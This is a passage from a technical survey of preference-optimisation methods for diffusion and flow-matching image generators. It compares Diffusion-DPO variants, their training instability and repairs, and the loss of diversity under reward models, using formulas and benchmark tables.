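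$$s=\beta'\left(\lVert\varepsilon_\star-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\varepsilon_\star-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right)$$

If $\varepsilon_\star$ is the added noise, this reduces to Diffusion-DPO. DDSPO still gets its noisy latents by adding noise to finished images, so it replaces only half of the forward-noising approximation. Its advantage is probably a steadier target, since a model's prediction averages over many possible images while the added noise corresponds to just one.

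The good and bad models can be two copies of the generator, one fine-tuned on the winners and the other on the losers. Alternatively, the reference model can supply both targets without human labels, using the full prompt for the winner and a damaged prompt for the loser, for example one with 40% to 70% of its words removed.

In the second version, the winner's target is the reference model's own prediction, so the first error in the formula is zero and the winner's implicit reward can never be positive. The winner's term only keeps the generator close to the reference model. All the improvement comes from moving away from what the reference model would generate for the damaged prompt, much as classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt during sampling.

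In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, every method used the same training pairs, which were made from full and damaged prompts. The GenEval score rose from 42.5 to 48.4 with Diffusion-DPO and to 50.5 with DDSPO. Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real photographs, worsened from 13.1 to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO and to 16.4 with DDSPO.

A second comparison concerns the look of the images. The last column shows whether the method used the human choices in Pick-a-Pic:

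| Training | SD 1.5: HPSv2 | SD 1.5: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv2 | SDXL: PickScore | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.95 | 21.14 | 27.89 | 22.27 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.25 | 21.34 | 28.55 | 22.61 | Yes |
| SPO | 27.50 | 21.41 | 29.21 | 23.11 | Yes |
| DDSPO | 27.60 | 21.50 | 29.09 | 22.71 | Yes |
| DDSPO, damaged prompts | 27.46 | 21.35 | 28.78 | 22.70 | No |

The last row shows that DDSPO, which used no human comparisons, did at least as well as Diffusion-DPO, which used hundreds of thousands. Either Diffusion-DPO learns little from its labels, or these two metrics mostly reward a general polish that a generator can learn without human preference data. The second explanation would weaken much of the evidence in this field, which relies on the same metrics. SPO's lead on SDXL suggests that human preferences can still help when the method uses them well.

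### Recovering the path by inversion

*Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) replaces the noised images with an estimate of the path that led to each image. It gets this estimate by running DDIM backwards, from the image to the noise. DDIM is a deterministic sampler, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Each backward step needs the noise prediction at a state it hasn't reached yet, so it uses the prediction from the neighbouring state instead, which is accurate when the steps are small.

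On a path that belongs to the generator in training, the generator's own error is close to zero. What remains of the log-ratio is the squared distance between its predictions and those of the reference model:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\;\propto\;\sum_t\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

This formula is simpler than the one with four errors, but it would count any departure from the reference model on the winner's path as a higher reward, because a distance has no direction. The sign also depends on which model the path comes from. Li and colleagues describe a procedure that takes the path from the reference model. The reference model's error is then zero, and the same algebra gives a minus sign. The experiments therefore support the method better than the derivation does.

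On SDXL, PickScore (here divided by 100) was 0.223 without training, 0.227 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.232 with Inversion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods tied at 0.212. More accurate inversion seemed to help, since PickScore rose from 0.228 with 20 backward steps to 0.232 with 80.

Li and colleagues report that their method trains more than twice as fast as Diffusion-DPO when it uses 20 backward steps and more than four times as fast when it uses 80. They measure speed in training steps, which leaves out the dozens of network passes that inversion adds per image. Their own run of Diffusion-DPO also fell short of the released model because of limited hardware.

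In the Inversion-DPO user study, people preferred Inversion-DPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 72.7% of the time and to the original SDXL's 66.5% of the time. This suggests that participants may have liked Diffusion-DPO's images less than the original SDXL's, the opposite of what Wallace and colleagues found.

### Keeping the noise

For images that a developer generates specially for training, there is an easier way to find the path, which is to save the starting noise. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, do this in a method called PNAPO. Flow-matching models follow nearly straight paths, so a point on the line between the saved noise and the image should be close to a state the generator really visited. The loss is the velocity version of Diffusion-DPO's, with each image's own noise in place of fresh noise:

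$$s=\beta'\left(\lVert(x_T-x_0)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert(x_T-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right)$$

Lu and colleagues argue that this must be a better approximation because knowing the noise removes one source of mismatch from the divergence between the assumed and true paths. Their inequality doesn't quite prove this, since its two sides average the remaining mismatch over different noises, but the conclusion is plausible for nearly straight paths.

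The method can't use Pick-a-Pic or any other dataset that doesn't include the noise used to generate its images. Lu and colleagues instead generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts with the model to be trained, and used HPSv2.1 to pick the preferred image in each pair.

They also made $\beta'$ depend on the gap $\delta$ between the two HPSv2.1 scores, through the factor $2\sigma(\delta)-1$. This is 0 for equal scores, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and close to 1 for a large gap, so near-ties hardly affect training. A second factor halves $\beta'$ over the course of the run. These are results for FLUX.1-dev:

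| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 30.50 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 |
| Saved noise | 23.06 | 31.08 |
| Varying $\beta'$, fresh noise | 23.00 | 30.96 |
| Saved noise and varying $\beta'$ | 23.19 | 31.71 |

PNAPO gains 0.22 points over Diffusion-DPO on PickScore. Saved noise accounts for 0.09 of this and the varying $\beta'$ for the other 0.13, about three quarters of it through the score gap. The varying $\beta'$ helps much less with fresh noise. Recording how much better the winner is seems to help at least as much as a more accurate path. On GenEval, PNAPO raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.65 to 0.69 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 0.68 to 0.73, while Diffusion-DPO raised each by 0.01. In a study with ten participants, PNAPO won clearly on visual appeal (72%) but only narrowly on matching the text (52%).

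Training took 35 GPU-hours for FLUX.1-dev, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO, and the ratio was the same for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These figures seem to exclude the time needed to generate and score the 40,000 images.

If paths were perfectly straight, neither the winner nor the loser would produce any gradient at the start of training. The reference model made both images, so its velocity on a straight path would equal $x_T-x_0$ everywhere and its error would be zero. The generator starts as a copy of the reference model, so its error would be zero too. Real paths curve slightly, and PNAPO's initial gradient comes from that curvature. The closer an approximation comes to the reference model's true path, the less the winner's implicit reward can rise, and the more the gap has to grow by lowering the loser's.

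## Why preference training of the generator becomes unstable

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. Training can widen this gap equally well by lowering the generator's denoising error on the winner or by raising it on the loser. Raising the error on the loser often raises the error on the winner too.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on both images of a pair and $\beta'$ is 100. Here are two generators that training could produce:

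| | Error on winner | Error on loser | Reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Generator A | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Generator B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 |

Generator A has improved by 0.01 on the winner and stayed the same on the loser, so its gap is 0.01 before multiplying by $\beta'$. Generator B is worse by 0.02 on the winner and 0.05 on the loser, so its gap is 0.03 and its loss is lower than A's.

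Training tends to widen the gap between the two errors mainly by raising the loser's. The winner's error can't fall below zero, and in practice it stops well above that, but the loser's error can keep growing. The gradient of a squared error also grows with the error, so the gradient from the loser gets stronger as its prediction gets worse, while the gradient from the winner gets weaker as its prediction improves. The sigmoid eventually shrinks both gradients, but by the same factor, so it doesn't restore the balance.

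*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this drift in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over 2,000 training steps, the errors on winners and losers both rose while the gap between them kept widening, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. In longer runs, PickScore and HPSv2 rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO has a similar problem in language models, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but the preferred responses become less likely on average. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are just as good, but they may be worse. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sometimes sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct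 refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar representations inside the model. Removing those pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a term that trains directly on the preferred responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism, since it found that a single training step on one pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar to the preferred one. Lowering the likelihood of a rejected response could presumably lower the likelihood of similar preferred responses in the same way.

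Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace one cause of instability to the DPO loss. They show that this loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the data set. If some response outside the data set is at least as good as those in it, the best model under this objective gives every response in the data set, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its original probability.

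With suitable weights, the denoising errors summed over noise levels give a bound on an image's likelihood, so a rising error on the winner suggests that the generator has become less likely to make that image. At high noise this can be harmless, because the noisy latent fits many images and the generator's prediction may have moved towards a different but equally good one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to hurt language models in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. An image prompt, such as one for a castle at dusk, has far more acceptable results, so a drop in the winner's likelihood may matter less.

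The analogy is weaker at low noise. There the latent nearly determines the image, so a good generator should predict it accurately, and a clear rise in error means that the generator has become worse at denoising. Unlike probabilities, errors also don't have to add up to a fixed total. A language model that makes one response less likely must make others more likely, but a diffusion model can get worse at denoising every image at once, and it then produces broken images rather than different ones.

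### Capping the loser's contribution

The simplest repair is to stop rewarding the generator once its error on the loser has risen far enough. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, needed this for a Diffusion-DPO baseline that they trained repeatedly on new pairs. Their work is on robots, whose movements a diffusion model generates. Write $\Delta_w$ for the fall in the error on the winner, relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ for the rise in the error on the loser. The capped loss is

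$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w+\min(\Delta_l,\kappa)]\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\max(\Delta_l-\kappa,0)\big)\right]$$

with $\kappa=0.02$. Beyond a rise of 0.02, the loser adds nothing more to the gap, and the second term penalises any further rise.

The cap reverses the order of the two generators in the example. Generator A keeps its gap of 0.01, while B's falls to $-0.02+0.02=0$. But the cap doesn't directly prevent the error on the winner from rising. A generator with errors of 0.11 on the winner and 0.12 on the loser would have the same capped gap as A, despite being worse than the reference model on both images.

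Rho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, which probably made a cap more necessary. At that setting, an error gap of 0.02 gives the winner a predicted chance of only 50.5%, so the sigmoid hardly weakens the gradient. In image training, $\beta'$ is usually in the thousands, so the gradient fades much sooner.

Besides adding the cap, they renewed the reference model and the pairs in every round, limited gradient size and averaged the weights over time. They report that their changes made training substantially more stable, but give no figures for the cap alone. It is not yet known how much the cap would help an image generator.

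### Scaling the loser's gradient

Diffusion-SDPO protects the winner more directly, by reducing the loser's gradient whenever it would raise the error on the winner. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the generator's weights, and let $\lambda$ multiply the loser's. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the error on the winner changes by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

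If the two gradients point in unrelated or opposing directions, $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative and the step is safe. Otherwise the error on the winner doesn't rise as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

For example, suppose the loser's gradient points the same way as the winner's and is twice as long. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO uses $\lambda=1$, so the loser's term is larger and the error on the winner rises. At $\lambda=0.5$ the two terms cancel, and below that the error on the winner falls.

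Computing both gradients with respect to every weight would be slow, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output and multiply the limit by $1-\mu$ as a safety margin. This adds almost no computation, but it weakens the guarantee, which strictly holds only for the full gradients and very small steps. The guarantee also covers only the current pair, so the error on other winners can still rise.

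The table compares Diffusion-SDPO with ordinary Diffusion-DPO and with fine-tuning on the winners alone. PickScore and HPSv2 are multiplied by 100:

| Generator | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.88 | 26.97 | −0.05 |
| | Winners only | 21.68 | 28.38 | 0.66 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 0.17 |
| | Diffusion-SDPO | 21.74 | 28.27 | 0.62 |
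| SDXL | None | 22.90 | 29.00 | 0.90 |
| | Winners only | 22.28 | 28.83 | 0.85 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 29.27 | 1.02 |
| | Diffusion-SDPO | 23.08 | 29.38 | 1.03 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 22.52 | 28.89 | 0.99 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 19.98 | 24.67 | −0.78 |
| | Diffusion-SDPO | 23.14 | 29.91 | 1.11 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-SDPO is far better than Diffusion-DPO but only about as good as training on only the winners. This makes sense because the safety margin there was $\mu=0.9$, which leaves only a tenth of the loser's gradient when the two prediction errors are nearly the same. On SDXL, training on only the winners made the generator worse, while Diffusion-SDPO improved it slightly, so the losers did contribute something.

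The most extreme result was on FLUX.1-dev, where ordinary Diffusion-DPO lowered the generator's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23, while Diffusion-SDPO raised it to 0.71. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, Diffusion-DPO left the generator almost unchanged. Fu and colleagues report no learning rate in between. The paper on noise-tracked pairs also trained FLUX.1-dev with Diffusion-DPO and saw a very small improvement, so the collapse depends on the settings. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, Diffusion-SDPO typically kept about a tenth of the loser's gradient. There was no winners-only run, so it's unclear how much that tenth helped.

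### Updating the reference model

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint, that Diffusion-DPO keeps the generator too close to its starting point. They replace the reference model with a copy of the current generator every few dozen steps. Immediately after each replacement the two models are identical, so every reward gap is zero and every pair's gradient weight returns to half its maximum.

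Without a limit, this made training less stable. With an update every 32 steps, Kang and colleagues saw the reward gap and the prediction error grow together until image quality broke down. More frequent updates made this worse because the generator had less time to build a reward gap and did so by making larger prediction errors.

Their remedy is to stop updating the reference model once it has moved too far from the original. They estimate this distance from the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a few winning images. The limit therefore works much like a check on the winner's error, but it applies to the reference model, not the generator.

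They measured how often each tuned generator beat the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five automatic scorers:

| Training | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 24.4 |
| $\beta$ lowered from 5,000 to 1,000 | 69.5 |
| Reference reset to the original at the limit | 69.6 |
| Reference updated, then frozen at the limit | 76.8 |
| The same, with more weight on high noise | 78.8 |
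| Winners only | 76.8 |

Freezing the reference model at the limit worked much better than resetting it to the original. But updating the reference model only brought Diffusion-DPO level with training on the winners alone. The extra weight on high noise added two points. The complete method beat the winners-only generator in 56% to 61% of direct comparisons on three sets of prompts.

Kang and colleagues also tested the generators as reward models by measuring how often the implicit reward was higher for the winner. On 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, the released Diffusion-DPO model was right 48.3% of the time, no better than guessing, and Kang and colleagues' model was right 60.1% of the time. Averaging over more noise draws might raise both figures. Still, Diffusion-DPO seems able to improve a generator's images without enabling it to rank other images.

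### Noise levels and penalty strength

Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward was smallest and least accurate at high noise. One reason may be that two heavily noised latents are hard to tell apart. If they also have the same noise, the network has nearly the same input and the same target for both, so the gradients of the winner and the loser almost cancel.

They compensated by drawing high noise levels more often and by increasing the weight on the implicit reward with the noise level, from 1 for nearly clean latents to 2 for nearly pure noise. Without reference updates, drawing high noise levels more often lowered the average win rate from 69.4% to 67.8%. Yang, Chen and Zhou had gained from a similar discount, but they trained on the generator's own trajectories.

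A constant weight also affects noise errors and velocity errors differently. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which trains a flow-matching model to colour old photographs, multiplies $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$, the ratio of the squared noise error to the squared velocity error. Each noise level then gets the same weight as in a noise-predicting model with a constant $\beta$. Without this factor, the weight at $t=0.9$ would be a hundred times larger. A value of $\beta$ that works for Stable Diffusion can therefore have a very different effect in FLUX.

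The penalty strength $\beta'$ also determines how far a pair can push the generator before the weight on its gradient becomes small. With $\beta'=5{,}000$, an error gap of 0.0004 already gives the winner an 88% chance of being preferred, and the weight falls to 0.12. With $\beta'=1{,}000$, the gap has to reach 0.002 for the same effect. A weaker penalty therefore lets the generator move further, possibly in the wrong direction.

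Raising the learning rate fivefold was disastrous in Kang and colleagues' experiment, but lowering the penalty fivefold had little effect. The penalty mattered more when *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to consistency models, which generate an image in a few steps. The paper tested penalty weights $\beta$ from 50 to 500, and only values of at least 200 improved on the untuned model.

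### Old pairs and hard pairs

Training only on the winning images in Pick-a-Pic raised the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lowered those of SDXL. This is probably because many of the dataset's images come from older generators, so the winners would be better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own images but worse than SDXL's. In that case, the winner's term in Diffusion-DPO pulls SDXL towards worse images, and only the difference between winner and loser provides useful information.

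Pairs made by the current generator avoid this mismatch, but the two outputs in a pair can be very similar, which makes labels less reliable and, if the findings on language models carry over, displacement more likely. Newer data doesn't guarantee stability either. Fu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on 186,000 pairs that they describe as high-quality, and training still collapsed.

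Curriculum DPO (Croitoru et al., 2024) introduces the hardest pairs, those with the most similar scores, last. A reward model scores many images for each prompt. Training begins with pairs whose scores are far apart, then adds closer pairs in four further stages, leaving out pairs below a minimum difference. The first four stages take up only 1,600 of the 10,000 training steps, and the rest of training draws from all the pairs above the minimum.

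The comparison with ordinary DPO was fairly well controlled, since both methods used the same reward models and the same number of steps. On simple animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the aesthetic score was 5.52 without training, 5.71 with DPO and 5.82 with the curriculum. Nine people also rated the images' looks from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.51 without training, 2.91 with DPO and 3.66 with the curriculum. DPO raised the automatic score but made the images less attractive to people, and the curriculum avoided this. Croitoru and colleagues credit the easy-to-hard order, but the minimum difference may also have helped by removing pairs with doubtful labels.

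### How the repairs compare

The best-controlled evidence concerns the weight on the loser. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues tested Diffusion-SDPO, scaling the loser's gradient by either a fixed factor or one that changes at each step. They also tested MaPO and DPOP, which protect the winner in other ways. MaPO drops the reference model and gives the winner a fixed weight, while DPOP, which comes from work on language models, penalises a fall in the winner's likelihood.

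| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 183 |
| MaPO | 21.24 | 27.60 | 162 |
| DPOP | 21.44 | 27.80 | 187 |
| Fixed scale | 21.58 | 28.03 | 183 |
| Adaptive scale, output gradients | 21.74 | 28.27 | 184 |
| Adaptive scale, full gradients | 21.76 | 28.28 | 314 |

A fixed scale gives about two thirds of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO, so most of the benefit comes from weakening the loser's term. The approximation based on output gradients also reduces the improvement very little. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is less fair, because Fu and colleagues evaluated released models where they could, and those may have had different training settings. They wrote their own versions of MaPO and DPOP for this generator.

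Gradient scaling and reference updates have not been compared directly, but both papers give win rates against the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPDv2 prompts. Diffusion-SDPO averages 77.3%. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues' method averages 78.1% and their winners-only generator 77.7%. Their method averages 82.3% in the 2026 version. Differences in prompts and random seeds could easily account for gaps of about a point.

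None of these papers compares the cap or the curriculum with gradient scaling or reference updates. A fair test would use the same generator, preference pairs and amount of tuning for each method. It would also include a run trained only on the preferred images, which is a strong baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and would use human ratings as well as automatic scores.

### Lost diversity with a separate scorer

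A generator trained against a separate scorer gets no reward for badly denoising rejected images from the preference dataset, because the scorer rates the generator's new samples. The generator can still over-optimise, as the one trained with DiNa-LRM did when it added unnecessary people to scenes. It can also lose diversity, because most scorers rate one image at a time, so a hundred nearly identical portraits can score as high as a hundred different ones.

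Even an accurate reward model can make the generator's outputs less diverse. Suppose the reference model uses two painting styles equally often, and people slightly prefer one, with a reward gap of 0.5. Under the usual KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the optimal generator uses the preferred style $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as often as the other. This ratio is 1.6 when $\beta=1$ but 148 when $\beta=0.1$, which almost eliminates the other style.

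Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss of diversity preference mode collapse. They blame mainly the biases of reward models, such as a taste for smooth, glossy images. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, a quarter for each of four measures:

- **Faces:** the average similarity between the faces in different portraits, so lower is better.
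- **Style:** how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- **Layout:** how little the positions of objects overlap in images made from the same prompt.
- **Tone:** how widely saturation, brightness and contrast vary.

Most of the prompts ask for specific faces, styles or tones, so the benchmark partly measures whether a generator can still follow varied instructions. The layout measure counts unmatched objects as a difference, so a generator that draws the wrong number of objects can appear more diverse.

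Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with the scorer HPSv2.1 in several ways. DanceGRPO is another version of GRPO for image generators, while SRPO sends gradients from the score back to the generator. D²-Align is their own remedy:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | Faces (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
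| DanceGRPO | 36.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 36.7 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 29.6 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 34.3 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |
| DanceGRPO with the correction | 31.9 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.641 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most diversity. Its style coverage fell by three quarters, and its GenEval score also dropped sharply.

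D²-Align changes the reward instead of the penalty. HPSv2.1 compares an image with a vector $e$ that represents the prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image. They therefore learn a correction $b$ to the prompt vector. Apart from some normalisation, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde e=(e-b)+1.5\,\big[(e+b)-(e-b)\big]=e+2b$$

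In the first stage, the generator stays frozen and training adjusts $b$ to raise the scores of its images. In the second stage, $b$ stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected reward. Chen and colleagues interpret $b$ as a correction for the scorer's bias. $b$ may also work by moving the scorer's target towards images the original generator already makes, so the second stage would change the generator less.

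D²-Align preserved diversity on all four measures while raising the HPSv2.1 score. In a study with 20 people and five generators, D²-Align received 48.2% of the votes for overall preference. It also received 33.7% of the votes for varying the tone as requested, compared with 26.7% for the untuned FLUX.1-dev and 7.7% for Flow-GRPO.

However, D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained it for 300. The steps are of different kinds, but some of the difference in diversity could come from how much training changed each generator.

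A fairer test applied the learned correction to DanceGRPO and left its other settings unchanged. This restored most of the lost GenEval score and improved every diversity measure, but it also removed more than four fifths of DanceGRPO's gain on HPSv2.1. Comparing the corrected model with an earlier checkpoint of ordinary DanceGRPO that has the same HPSv2.1 score would show whether the correction does more than limit optimisation.

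Adding a second reward also helped. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score to HPSv2.1, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone measure from 0.168 to 0.316, but both stayed below the untuned generator's values.
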